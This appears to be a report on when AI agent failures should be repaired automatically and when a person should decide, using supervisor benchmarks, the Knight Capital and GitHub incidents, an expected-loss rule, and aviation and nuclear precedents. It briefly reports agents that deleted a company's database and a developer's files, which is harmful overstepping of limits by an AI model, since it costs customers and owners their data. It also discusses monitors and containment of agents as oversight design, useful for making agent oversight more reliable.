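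Canale and Soulis measured the effect of an intervention by restoring the simulation to the moment before it. They let the agent continue five times with the supervisor's action and five times with its own, then compared the success rates. The runs with the agent's own action are necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help. When the researchers restarted failed jobs from a random step and corrected nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

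| Supervisor | Stepped in, of 62 failing jobs | Effect on failing jobs, in percentage points | Stepped in, of 25 jobs heading for success | Effect on those jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | +45.5 | 2 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | +43.5 | 3 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | +35.5 | 1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | +32.9 | 8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | +30.6 | 3 | 0.0 |

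No supervisor made the good jobs worse on average. When one stepped in needlessly, it mostly issued a refund or sent an e-mail in place of the agent's own, and the agent still finished the job. But Canale and Soulis kept only successful jobs that succeeded again in at least 80% of replays, and less reliable jobs would be easier to spoil. Failures were also far more common in the study than they are likely to be in practice. If 20 of 1,000 jobs were failing, a supervisor that stepped into 12% of good jobs would interrupt about 118 of them to reach the 20 bad ones.

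A model that could explain a failure couldn't always prevent one. When GPT-6.1 Sol was told that a job had failed and shown the whole record, the corrections it proposed raised success by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised the same jobs live. During live supervision, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make its original mistake afterwards. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear gap between them. *UndoBench* (2026) similarly tests separately whether an agent can do a job and whether it can recover when another system fails halfway through.

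### Knight Capital removes the new code

All of these success rates come from benchmarks, in which researchers choose the faults and can reset everything afterwards. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, found that evidence on reliable agent applications in general also comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. Companies and regulators tend to write detailed accounts of production incidents after something has gone badly wrong, so these accounts can't be used to calculate a success rate, but they are better evidence of the damage a mistaken repair can do.

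Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to the stock markets. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), the US market regulator's settlement order, explains how this happened, though Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight had installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers, but a technician had missed the eighth, which still had a function that Knight stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an order marker that had once activated that function. Seven servers handled orders with this marker correctly, but the eighth ran the old function, which no longer detected when an order had been filled and kept sending more.

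While staff searched for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. The old function was still present on those servers, so further orders activated it there. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in more than four million trades. The SEC found that removing the code worsened the problem, but didn't estimate how much of the loss the removal caused.

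This case shows how a rollback can fail even when it restores exactly the intended version. The servers went back to the old code, but the incoming orders still carried the marker meant for the new code. People chose this remedy, so the case isn't evidence that automatic repair is worse than human repair, but a program with a rule to restore the previous version would have failed in the same way.

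An automatic halt to trading would have helped Knight most, but it lacked that too. One of its accounts had a $2 million limit, but no program blocked orders when the account exceeded it. The main monitoring tool relied on somebody watching the screen, and it lagged when trading was heavy. A program could have cut off the orders at the limit without any information about the old function.

### GitHub's database moves across the country

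At GitHub, a program carried out the harmful remedy. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), maintenance work cut the connection between its main data centre on the US East Coast and the rest of its network for 43 seconds. Orchestrator, the program that manages GitHub's databases, responded with a *failover*, making database servers on the West Coast the new primaries (the copies that accept changes).

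When the connection returned, GitHub's applications began writing to the West Coast servers. But the East Coast servers held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, so each side had data that the other lacked. Switching back would have put some of that data at risk. By the time engineers met to decide what to do, the West Coast servers had accepted nearly 40 minutes of new changes, and many applications on the East Coast couldn't function with the delay of sending every request across the country.

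The engineers chose to protect the data and accept a longer disruption. They paused some features, restored servers from backups and waited for the copies to catch up. Service remained degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. GitHub lost no user data, but staff were still reconciling the stranded changes by hand when it published its analysis. One of the busiest groups of servers had 954 of these changes.

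Orchestrator had worked as configured. The connection would have been back if it had waited a minute, but nobody could have known that then, and in a long outage waiting would have done more harm. GitHub kept automatic failover within regions, where it is generally safe, but decided to stop it from moving primaries between regions. That decision seems right. The failover took moments, but reversing it took most of a day because customers had since used the new arrangement.

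### How repairs go wrong

Wrong diagnoses are common. On separate AIOpsLab problems, STRATUS with GPT-4o located the faulty component in 51.2% of cases and identified the cause in 34.6%. A wrong diagnosis doesn't always matter, since moving work off a faulty machine can help whatever the fault is. But confidently correcting the wrong thing can be worse than correcting nothing. In one failed job from Canale and Soulis's tests, the e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Most models rewrote it, which raised the agent's success from one in five continuations to four or all five. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund, and success fell from three in five to none.

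A sound repair can also be applied to the wrong target, as when Knight changed seven healthy servers. A sandbox may not catch this. Cai and colleagues admit that GuardedAct can automatically run a repair on the wrong service if the repair looks safe in simulation. Restarting a healthy service often looks safe but leaves the real fault in place. A program should therefore check that the target shows the fault before the repair runs, and that the fault is gone afterwards.

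Repeated repair attempts can turn a small mistake into a long disruption. Nine retries under STRATUS's rule could expose customers to nine periods of higher severity, even if the undo works every time. *Rebooting Microreboot* allows a planner up to three attempts to correct a proposal that fails its checks. These attempts are much safer because the rejected proposals never reach the live service. Attempts on a live service need a stricter limit, and a program that restarts shouldn't reset its count.

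A wrong repair is hardest to notice when the program that detects a problem and the program that repairs it share the same fault. Suppose 10% of repairs are wrong and a check misses 10% of the wrong ones. If the errors are independent, one repair in 100 is wrong and passes the check. If both programs rely on the same mistaken reading, as many as ten in 100 could be wrong and still pass. At GitHub, one program both classified the main data centre as unreachable and chose its replacement, without checking whether the applications could work with that choice.

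STRATUS reduces this risk by checking that the alert has stopped, user requests succeed, and the components are running. But these checks don't show that the data are intact, so the empty volume that Railway's agent reportedly attached could pass all three. Catching that would require something other than the repair program to count the customer's records before and after the repair.

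## Decide when remediation may run without a person

Whether a program or a reviewer should act depends on how much harm errors and delay would cause, as well as on how often reviewers miss faults and programs make wrong repairs. A program that is wrong half the time may still be the better choice if its mistakes cost little and every minute of delay costs hundreds of dollars. That error rate would be far too high for a repair that can wipe out a day's orders.

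### An expected-loss rule

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This requires estimating how often each misses failures or raises false alarms, how common failures are, and what right and wrong decisions are worth. Their criterion covers accuracy but not speed. The rule below adds the time each takes and the cost of asking a person. It is this report's own illustration, not an established standard, and its dollar amounts are hypothetical.

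Suppose a monitor raises an alarm after an agent acts, and there is one obvious remedy. A program can apply it at once, or a person can look first. In case A, the agent has changed a setting on an online shop's servers, and pages seem to be failing. The remedy is to restore the old setting. In case B, the agent seems to have damaged product descriptions in the shop's database. The remedy is to restore last night's copy, which would erase every order placed since then.

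| Input | Case A: restore a setting | Case B: restore a database |
|---|---|---|
| h, harm per minute from a real fault | $200 | $5 |
| tₕ, minutes until a person has applied the remedy | 15 | 15 |
| tₐ, minutes until a program has applied it | 1 | 1 |
| m, chance that the person misses a real fault | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| M, further harm if the person misses it | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| r, cost of the review | $50 | $50 |
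| f, chance that the person orders a needless remedy after a false alarm | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| W, cost of a needless remedy | $1,000 | $20,000 |

The expected loss depends on whether the alarm is right:

| | If the alarm is right | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| The program acts | h × tₐ | W |
| The person decides | h × tₕ + m × M + r | f × W + r |

Let p be the chance that the alarm is right. Weighting the two columns by p and 1 − p and comparing the rows shows that automatic remediation has the lower expected loss when

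p × [h × (tₕ − tₐ) + m × M] + r > (1 − p) × (1 − f) × W

The left side is what the program saves by not waiting for a person, including the cost of the review and the damage from faults that the person would have missed. The right side is the cost of the needless remedies that a person would have refused. The two sides are equal at the break-even value of p:

break-even p = [(1 − f) × W − r] / [h × (tₕ − tₐ) + m × M + (1 − f) × W]

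In case A, acting at once saves $200 × 14 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $3,800 if the fault is real, and a person would prevent 0.8 × $1,000 = $800 of loss if it isn't. The break-even probability of a real fault is 750 / 4,600, or about 16%, so the program could be wrong about five times in six and still be the better choice. In case B, acting at once saves $270, a person would prevent $18,000 of loss, and the break-even probability is 17,950 / 18,270, or about 98%.

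The person's response time matters much more in case A than in case B. If the person needs an hour instead of 15 minutes, perhaps because the alarm comes at night, the break-even value falls from 16% to about 6% in case A but only from 98% to 97% in case B. The best way to improve case B is to make the remedy less destructive. If engineers restore the old copy beside the live database and use it to replace only the damaged descriptions, a needless restore might cost $200 instead of $20,000, and the break-even value would fall to about 29%.

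Poor reviewers also make automatic remediation look better. If the person in case A approves 80% of needless remedies instead of 20%, the break-even value falls to about 4% because the review now prevents little, even though the program is no more accurate. A company that gets this result should try to improve the review or find a cheaper remedy before concluding that the program is good enough.

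The rule assumes that the remedy works whenever the alarm is right, so p has to be the probability both that the fault exists and that this remedy fixes it. For example, a monitor may correctly detect that pages are failing, but restoring a setting won't help if the cause is a broken network cable.

### When most alarms are false

Designers can easily overestimate p, because a detector that seems accurate can still be wrong most of the time if faults are rare. Let b be the share of actions that are faulty, d the share of faulty actions that raise an alarm, and a the share of harmless actions that raise one. Then

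p = (b × d) / [b × d + (1 − b) × a]

Suppose that an agent takes 100,000 actions, one in 1,000 is faulty, and the detector catches 95% of the faulty ones.

| | Alarm on 1% of harmless actions | Alarm on 0.1% of harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 999 | About 100 |
| p | 9% | 49% |
| Case A, break-even 16% | A person should decide | The program should act |
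| Case B, break-even 98% | A person should decide | A person should decide |

With the noisier detector, even case A fails the test. For automatic repair to be worthwhile, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.5% in case A and below about one in 59,000 harmless actions in case B. The case B rate is very hard to establish, because 95% confidence would require about 177,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

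A company can estimate p from the share of its past alarms that were right. It should do this separately for each type of alarm and remedy, since an average would mix reliable alarms about failing pages with doubtful ones about damaged data. The other inputs also need records; Dai and colleagues, for example, train their estimate of reversibility on logs that show whether earlier rollbacks succeeded within a time limit. A new agent has no such history, and an old one may behave differently after its model changes, so in either case the estimates need to start from cautious guesses.

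### Contain first, then ask

Acting and asking aren't the only choices. A program can often stop further harm at once and leave the repair to a person. In case A, it could move customers to servers that don't have the new setting. Suppose that this takes a minute, stops the harm completely, and costs $10 a minute in slower service until the person decides. The expected loss per alarm is then as follows:

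| Response in case A | p = 9% | p = 49% |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides, with no containment | $580 | $2,102 |
| The program repairs | $931 | $610 |
| The program contains, then the person decides | $477 | $877 |

With the noisy detector, containment is the cheapest response and automatic repair is the most expensive. Containing the fault while a person decides is better than leaving it alone whenever p × h exceeds the cost per minute of containment, which here means when p is above 5%. With the better detector, repairing immediately is cheapest on these figures, because leaving the repair to a person, who misses some real faults, costs more than the needless repairs.

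Containment saves much less in case B, where the damaged descriptions cost only $5 a minute. At a p of 49%, the expected loss when a person decides is about $1,209, of which $1,025 comes from reviewers ordering unnecessary restores. Better evidence in the escalation record would therefore reduce the loss more than a faster response would.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes monitors that either halt an agent or escalate to a person. Doing both is usually better, because the halt gives the person time to read the escalation. But halting an agent can prolong an outage, so the designer should work out beforehand where it can stop safely.

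Automatic action is easiest to justify before a change has been saved. When EffectMatch rejects a provisional change to invoice 4711, nothing needs undoing, and a mistaken rejection does little harm beyond delay. If the delay costs $20 and a review costs $50, automatic rejection has the lower expected loss at any value of p, because the right side of the rule is at most $20 and the left side is at least $50. This no longer holds if the change is urgent, such as cancelling a key that an intruder is using. A person still has to look at repeated rejections, since they may mean that the list of approved effects is wrong.

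### What the averages leave out

An expected loss estimated from past repairs can miss a rare disaster. Suppose that a needless repair in case A usually costs $1,000 but that one in 10,000 destroys data worth $50 million. This adds $5,000 to the average cost and raises the break-even value from 16% to 55%, so even the better detector would no longer justify automatic repair. A company that had logged 2,000 needless repairs would probably not have seen the disaster and would put the cost at $1,000. Even if the average were favourable, a small firm couldn't survive a $50 million loss. Automatic remedies therefore need both a good average and a hard limit on the damage they can do, such as a maximum number of records or machines they can affect.

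The rule also treats each alarm as a separate event. If a faulty network makes 500 healthy servers look broken, a program that restarts each of them could cause a complete outage. This would do far more than 500 times the harm of a single needless restart, because no healthy servers would be left to carry the traffic. A value of p estimated from ordinary days would not apply on a day like this. The program should therefore stop making repairs and call a person when alarms arrive much faster than usual.

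The harm a remedy can do also depends on when it runs, so one that does little harm at three in the morning may do much more at noon. Dai and colleagues point out that restarting a service can corrupt work in progress, and that rolling back a healthy copy of a service removes capacity just when demand may be rising.

Some of the harm falls on people who have no part in the decision. When PocketOS lost its database, renters stood at counters without cars, and counting only PocketOS's own losses would have left out most of their trouble. A designer should weigh such losses by how much they harm the people affected, even where the company would never have to pay for them, though this still gives those people no say.

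Other effects, such as publishing somebody's medical record or cutting off their disability payment, shouldn't be weighed against downtime at all. The designer should rule out automatic remedies with these effects before calculating anything, and leave the decision to a person who can hear the affected individual's side.

For everything else, it's worth repeating the calculation with pessimistic inputs. If doubling W or halving p changes the answer, the numbers aren't good enough to justify automatic repair, and containment followed by a question is safer. Case A with 0.1% false alarms fails this test because either change makes containment the better choice. If only 0.02% of harmless actions raised an alarm, p would be about 83%, and automatic repair would remain the best response under either change.

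### One or two seconds on a runway

Designers of aircraft and industrial plants faced the same choice long before AI agents existed. Many accept a principle called human-centred automation, under which a person must always keep final authority. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) argues that this isn't always wise, using a takeoff as his main example.

If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway, the standard rule is that the pilot should abort the takeoff if the aircraft is slower than a critical speed called V1, and otherwise continue and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and start to slow down. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

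Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert and proved, within his model, that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because it isn't clear whether the engine has failed. Between these cases, who should decide depends on the situation. In the model, pilots could keep the decision throughout only if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". In experiments with Takae and Moray, however, better displays alone didn't make people's decisions as accurate as passing authority between pilot and computer did.

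Inagaki also warns that computers fail, that watching for those failures gives a person extra work, and that automation that behaves unexpectedly can confuse the people who work with it. At Nagoya in 1994, a pilot unintentionally put an Airbus into a mode for breaking off the landing and then tried to land anyway. The computer pushed the aircraft up more strongly than the pilot pushed it down, and the aircraft crashed. An engineer could get into a similar struggle when editing a setting that a program keeps restoring, so an automatic repair should show who is in control and stop when a person takes over.

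Laboratory evidence on who should start the automation is mixed. In one experiment that Inagaki reviews, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided when to hand over a task. Another found that self-starting automation may do better when the workload rises abruptly. Tired people were also less likely to use automation when they should have, which is a reason not to rely on a tired reviewer to request an automatic repair.

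Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, apply similar reasoning to cars. The car ahead brakes sharply, and the driver behind doesn't react. A computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes. If its two checks fail independently, the chance that a warning prevents the accident is

P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer notices that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds in time)

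Automatic braking removes the last factor. With made-up probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.80, a warning would prevent about 75% of these accidents and automatic braking about 94%. False alarms are equally likely with both but worse with automatic braking, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the computer could reduce false alarms by waiting as long as possible before it judges the situation. A later warning is less useful because the driver has less time to react, but automatic brakes need very little time. A program can therefore use some of the time it saves to gather better evidence. Suppose the program in case A measures for four more minutes before it acts, and this reduces false alarms from 1% to 0.1%. Then p rises from 9% to 49%, while the break-even value rises only from 16% to 20% because the program still acts ten minutes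 before a person would. Many automatic repairs would probably be safer if they started a little later.

### Pulling an aircraft away from the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an aircraft to keep it from flying into the ground. Weber, writing for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that such crashes cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Warnings don't help a pilot who has blacked out in a tight turn, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) puts the resulting incapacitation at 28 seconds. Under the rule, the case for acting without consent is about as strong as it can be, because the unconscious pilot is certain to miss the fault and the harm is death.

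Auto GCAS has been in the F-16 since November 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain, and takes over if a collision is imminent. On fighters, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to Inagaki, it first warns the pilot and doesn't step in if the pilot pulls up hard enough. He puts it at level six of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the automation acts unless a person vetoes it.

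*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) lists three principles for the system, in order of priority: "Do No Harm", "Do Not Interfere" and "Prevent Collisions". The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains the order. A system that can't tell whether it is helping could fly a sound aircraft into the ground, and pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them without its protection. LeClair and colleagues also report that pilots of small aircraft often ignore or disable warning systems that raise too many false alarms.

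The engineers put these priorities into practice in several ways:

- Auto GCAS acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have acted, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). By then, a collision is very likely unless somebody intervenes.
- It doesn't act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, or during landing and aerial refuelling. These conditions come from the requirements in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).
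- The same requirements let the pilot interrupt a manoeuvre, start one or switch the system off. The manoeuvre must not leave the aircraft out of control.
- The system tells the pilot when a manoeuvre starts and ends, and records data about each one.

Most of this also applies to agents. A repair program should not act if its monitor has stopped reporting or its last backup failed. It should also have a list of times when it must not run, such as planned migrations, when measurements that usually signal a fault are expected. If a person can interrupt a repair, the repair needs points where it can stop with the data in a consistent state.

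The FAA VAIL Project states that the F-16 has had no accidents of this type in the more than eight years since Auto GCAS was installed. That is impressive, although the project develops such systems and doesn't give the number of flying hours. Auto GCAS's task is also easier than that of most repair programs. It uses no machine learning, the terrain hardly changes, and a fighter needs only one manoeuvre. An agent that repairs a database has no comparable map of what depends on what.

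LeClair and colleagues accept that even a good safety system will sometimes cause harm, and they propose weighing the small risk of a collision it induces against the collisions it prevents. Regulators already do this for systems that keep aircraft apart. Their flight tests of a version for small aircraft lasted 61.3 hours, which is far too short to measure how often a rare malfunction occurs. A few weeks of successful repairs is likewise too short to measure rare malfunctions in a repair program.

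*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes many collision-avoidance systems as supervisors that do not intervene in safe situations. Their interventions are also limited. Auto GCAS, for example, steers the aircraft away from the ground but does not go on to complete the mission, so it resembles automatic containment more than automatic repair.

### Thirty minutes in a nuclear control room

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a rule for faults that develop more slowly. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) tells inspectors that if a fault needs a response in less than about 30 minutes, the safety systems should start automatically and do their job without human help. The designer has to show that the plant can stay safe for about 30 minutes before it depends on an operator's actions.

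Under the rule, the machine starts at once without waiting for the operators, who get 30 minutes to understand what is happening. ONR calls the 30 minutes a design principle, and it is not a measurement of how long people take. ONR bases it on the premise that people make the most mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms at once. An international guide that ONR cites suggests allowing 60 minutes for work outside the control room.

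For each task, the designer checks that the time available exceeds the time required, with a margin for error. The time available runs from when the operator sees the alert until the last moment the response can still work. The time required covers noticing, diagnosing, planning and carrying out the response. For invoice 4711, the reviewer had about 22 minutes between the last reading and the deadline for a decision. If calling the bank takes ten minutes, a person can reasonably decide, but if nobody at the bank answers before the afternoon, the company needs an automatic hold on the message.

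The safety system must also last long enough, for instance by having enough cooling water. Designers of containment for agents can easily forget this. A program may hold new orders in a queue while a reviewer investigates, but if the queue fills up in 10 minutes, a reviewer who needs 20 minutes can't decide in time.

ONR allows exceptions when the task is simple. A crane driver may get credit for reacting in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already paying attention, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop. An engineer watching a single change go live is in a similar position, unlike someone who has just received an escalation about an unfamiliar agent.

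Pilots can switch off Auto GCAS, but ONR expects a design in which operators can't cancel a correct safety action while the signal that triggered it persists. Operators may start the safety system early and may step in if it fails. For agents, the best arrangement probably combines the two approaches. A reviewer should be able to stop an automatic repair, because it changes data and the reviewer may know something the program doesn't take into account. Lifting containment while the deviation persists should be harder for the reviewer, and the agent should never be able to lift its own containment. Inagaki and Sheridan describe a *soft protection* for cars, in which the steering wheel stiffens when the driver starts a dangerous lane change, but the driver can still overcome the resistance. Similarly, a reviewer might have to record what they checked before they can release the agent.

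For agents, the useful part of the reactor requirement is that somebody must show, before the system runs, that people will have enough time for whatever it leaves to them. The 30-minute figure shouldn't be copied, because a reactor can do enormous harm and its designers have years to prepare, whereas an agent's mistake may be trivial or may be complete within nine seconds.

### A decision table

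AWS recommends sorting an agent's actions by impact and reversibility into those it may take alone, those it must report and those that need approval. Remedies need the same sorting because they are also actions, but the choice also depends on how fast the harm grows and how often the alarm is right. Partnership on AI adds another factor, the agent's affordances, which are what its design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools. Estimates of W become less reliable as an agent gets more freedom.

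The table below combines these considerations with the expected-loss rule. For each pair of alarm and remedy, a designer should read the table from the top and stop at the first row that applies. Whoever approves the result should do so before the agent starts work, because they are choosing which mistakes the company will accept.

| Situation | What the program does | What the person does | Example |
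|---|---|---|---|
| The change is still provisional, and delay is cheap | Rejects it and reports the reason | Looks into repeated rejections | An unapproved notification for invoice 4711, before the database saves it |
| The monitor or the backup has failed, or alarms are arriving much faster than usual | Repairs nothing, and contains the fault if that is safe | Decides on any repair | 500 servers that seem to fail in the same minute |
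| The remedy could violate somebody's rights, endanger people or cause a loss the company couldn't survive | Contains the fault if that is safe | Decides on any repair | Cutting off a disability payment |
| Automatic repair has the lowest expected loss even with pessimistic inputs, and somebody has tested the remedy and limited its reach | Checks the target, repairs it, measures the result and reports | Reviews the repair afterwards and can stop it | Case A with 0.02% false alarms |
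| Containment costs less than the harm it should prevent, and it will last until a person can decide | Contains the fault and escalates | Chooses the repair | Case A with 0.1% or 1% false alarms |
| None of the above | Keeps a snapshot and escalates | Decides whether to act at all | Case B |

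## Keep people answerable for automatic remediation

When a program repairs damage by itself, a company can hold the person who decided to allow that kind of repair accountable for the rule, even though nobody decides each case. The company has to assign this responsibility before the first repair runs, because after a bad repair, the people who wrote the rule, granted the permissions and ran the monitor can all plausibly blame one another.

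In *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), Shi and DiFranzo treat accountability as a procedure in which somebody has to answer to a person or body that can question them, judge what happened and require a correction. A log can be evidence in that procedure but can't replace it. Shi and DiFranzo read 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers, to see which controls they clearly described. They found monitoring or traces in 37, a way to recover from a wrong action in two, and a way to challenge an action in one. These counts cover only what was published, and a document may omit controls that exist. One person also did most of the coding.

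### An owner for every rule

Each rule for automatic remediation needs one named owner who has accepted its estimates and limits and has the authority to change the rule or stop it at once. If stopping it means asking another department to cancel a credential, the owner can't do much in the seconds or even hours that matter. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly argues that an organisational chart proves little about human oversight. It says a company should be able to show who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers their intervention and where they escalate.

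An entry for a rule about invoices might look like this (the details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | If an invoice update has an effect that nobody approved, remove the effect and set the invoice back to pending |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, with the finance systems lead as deputy |
| Powers | Either can change or suspend the rule and cancel the repair program's credential |
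| Limits | 20 invoices an hour, none above $10,000 |
| Record | One entry per repair, with the version of the rule and a copy of the rows it overwrote |
| Review | A random sample every week, and every complaint |
| Complaints | Accounts payable answers within two working days |
| Expiry | After six months, or when the agent's model or the payment process changes |

The copy of the overwritten rows lets somebody undo a wrong rollback. Apart from this copy, the record would have the same fields as an escalation record, even though nobody reads it at the time. The company has to store the record outside the database that the program restores, or a rollback could erase the evidence of what it replaced.

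The expiry date forces somebody to review the rule after the business has changed. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* gives related advice on standing approvals, which let an agent repeat an operation that a person has approved once. Because the person decides when granting the approval rather than before each operation, AWS recommends limiting each approval to a specific command, form of input or resource. It also recommends that people be able to audit and revoke approvals, and advises against approving every future operation of a given type.

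An owner's authority usually ends at the company's boundary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. Under shared rules, the companies should agree beforehand who repairs an effect that crosses between them and who bears the cost. In an open environment there may be nobody to agree with, so the owner should probably restrict automatic repairs to the company's own systems.

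### Who answers for a second payment

Suppose the rule in the table runs on invoice 4711 just after the agent marks it as paid. The program removes the unapproved notification and sets the invoice back to pending. But the bank has already sent the money. The program didn't check for that, so the next morning's payment run pays the vendor again.

Some people would say that a person should have approved this rollback. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* describes the assurance behind this view, that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the automation. A person can notice a fact that nobody wrote into the rule, and the vendor can ask that person about the decision. The owner of a rule judges its average result over thousands of cases and may never look at the one that went wrong. Amazon's practice gives this view some support. Wharton's *Developments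 in Accountable AI* reports that the company added reviews by senior engineers after outages, some of which internal documents had linked to AI-assisted changes.

The opposing view is that the person in the loop often takes the blame without having had control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for cases in which people wrongly hold somebody responsible who had little control over an automated system. According to a summary of her talk by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

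Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, objects to relying on human reviewers because they stop paying attention. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that he told The Register that human-in-the-loop oversight isn't the gold standard. If he is right, the people who set the permissions and rules should carry most of the responsibility, because those limits still apply when a reviewer is tired. Amazon's published guidance doesn't go as far, since AWS still asks for human approval of high-risk actions such as deleting data or moving money.

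One of Amazon's outages shows how easily the nearest person gets blamed. Wharton reports that Amazon gave the root cause as an engineer acting on "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal ..." But somebody had also left the wiki out of date, and somebody had let the agent use it as a source. The published account is too short to divide the blame fairly among them.

The second payment for invoice 4711 comes out differently depending on what people knew and could do:

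| What happened | Who should answer for the second payment |
|---|---|
| A manager saw "Unexpected notification. Roll back?", had 30 seconds and agreed | Mainly whoever designed the request, because it left out the bank |
| A manager saw that nobody had checked the bank, had 20 minutes and a phone number, and agreed without calling | Mainly the manager |
| The program acted under the rule, and the owner had never considered payments already sent | Mainly the owner |
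| The program acted under the rule, and the owner had asked for a bank check that an executive refused to fund | Mainly the executive |

Involving a person in each decision therefore makes that person responsible only if they have the evidence, time and power to decide otherwise. The same test applies to the rule's owner, who can also be blamed for failures they couldn't control. For routine repairs, the owner is still the better person to hold responsible, because adding a bank check to the rule prevents double payment on every later invoice, while a manager's call to the bank prevents only one. The case for individual decisions is strongest when a repair depends on facts about one person that no rule can anticipate, for example when it would stop somebody's disability payment.

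None of this should delay putting things right. The company has to recover the second payment and correct its accounts whoever was at fault.

### Let affected people challenge a repair

People harmed by a repair may not know that an agent exists. Suppose a program restores a car rental database from an hour-old copy and deletes a booking that a customer has just made. The database looks healthy and the program records a success, but the customer finds out at the rental counter. Shi and DiFranzo found that 30 of their 63 documents clearly described effects on third parties, but rarely included any procedure for those people.

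They recommend starting with an identifier for the action, so that someone can find the event without access to the agent's console or the original instructions. The affected person should also learn what authority and policy the organisation relied on, who reviews a challenge and what remedy is available. In the rental customer's case, staff should be able to use a reference number on the booking confirmation to find the rollback that removed the booking.

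Where possible, the company should tell customers about the loss before they discover it themselves. The program can compare the restored database with the one from just before the rollback and list every customer whose data differ. Staff can then contact those customers while cars are still available.

The evidence also has to last long enough. A log that expires after 30 days won't help a customer who booked in April for August. But keeping detailed logs indefinitely would expose workers and customers to surveillance. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting retention by type of action, preserving selected evidence when a dispute begins, and giving each audience its own view of the same record. An auditor may need the credentials and the policy version, while the customer needs only the part about the booking.

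Someone other than the rule's owner should hear the challenge, so that owners don't judge their own rules. A successful challenge has to change the result, for instance by restoring the booking or paying for another car. The program also has to recognise the correction as a person's decision, or it may treat the restored booking as a new deviation and delete it again.

### What the EU AI Act requires

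The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on *high-risk* systems, such as an agent that sifts job applications. The agents that deleted PocketOS's database and the developer's files would probably fall outside this class, as would most agents that process invoices. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's draft guidelines as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", so a company can't take a system out of the class by adding a reviewer.

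The European Commission's *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages give the official wording. Articles 12 and 14 concern how a system is built, and Article 26 sets duties for *deployers*, generally the organisations that use it.

| Article | Main requirements | What this means for automatic remediation |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime, including those relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation | The log should include repairs, and a rollback must not erase it |
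| 14, human oversight | People can understand and monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state | Somebody must be able to interrupt or reverse a repair |
| 26, deployers | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support; the deployer monitors the system and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | Naming an owner isn't enough if nobody has trained them or given them the power to act |

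Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face matching, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

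Automatic remediation therefore seems compatible with the three articles, as long as people can effectively oversee it. Suppose a recruitment agent wrongly marks 400 applicants as rejected and a program restores their status within a minute. The quick repair serves Article 14's aim of minimising risks to fundamental rights. But a program that people couldn't stop, or whose changes they couldn't undo, would be hard to reconcile with Article 14.

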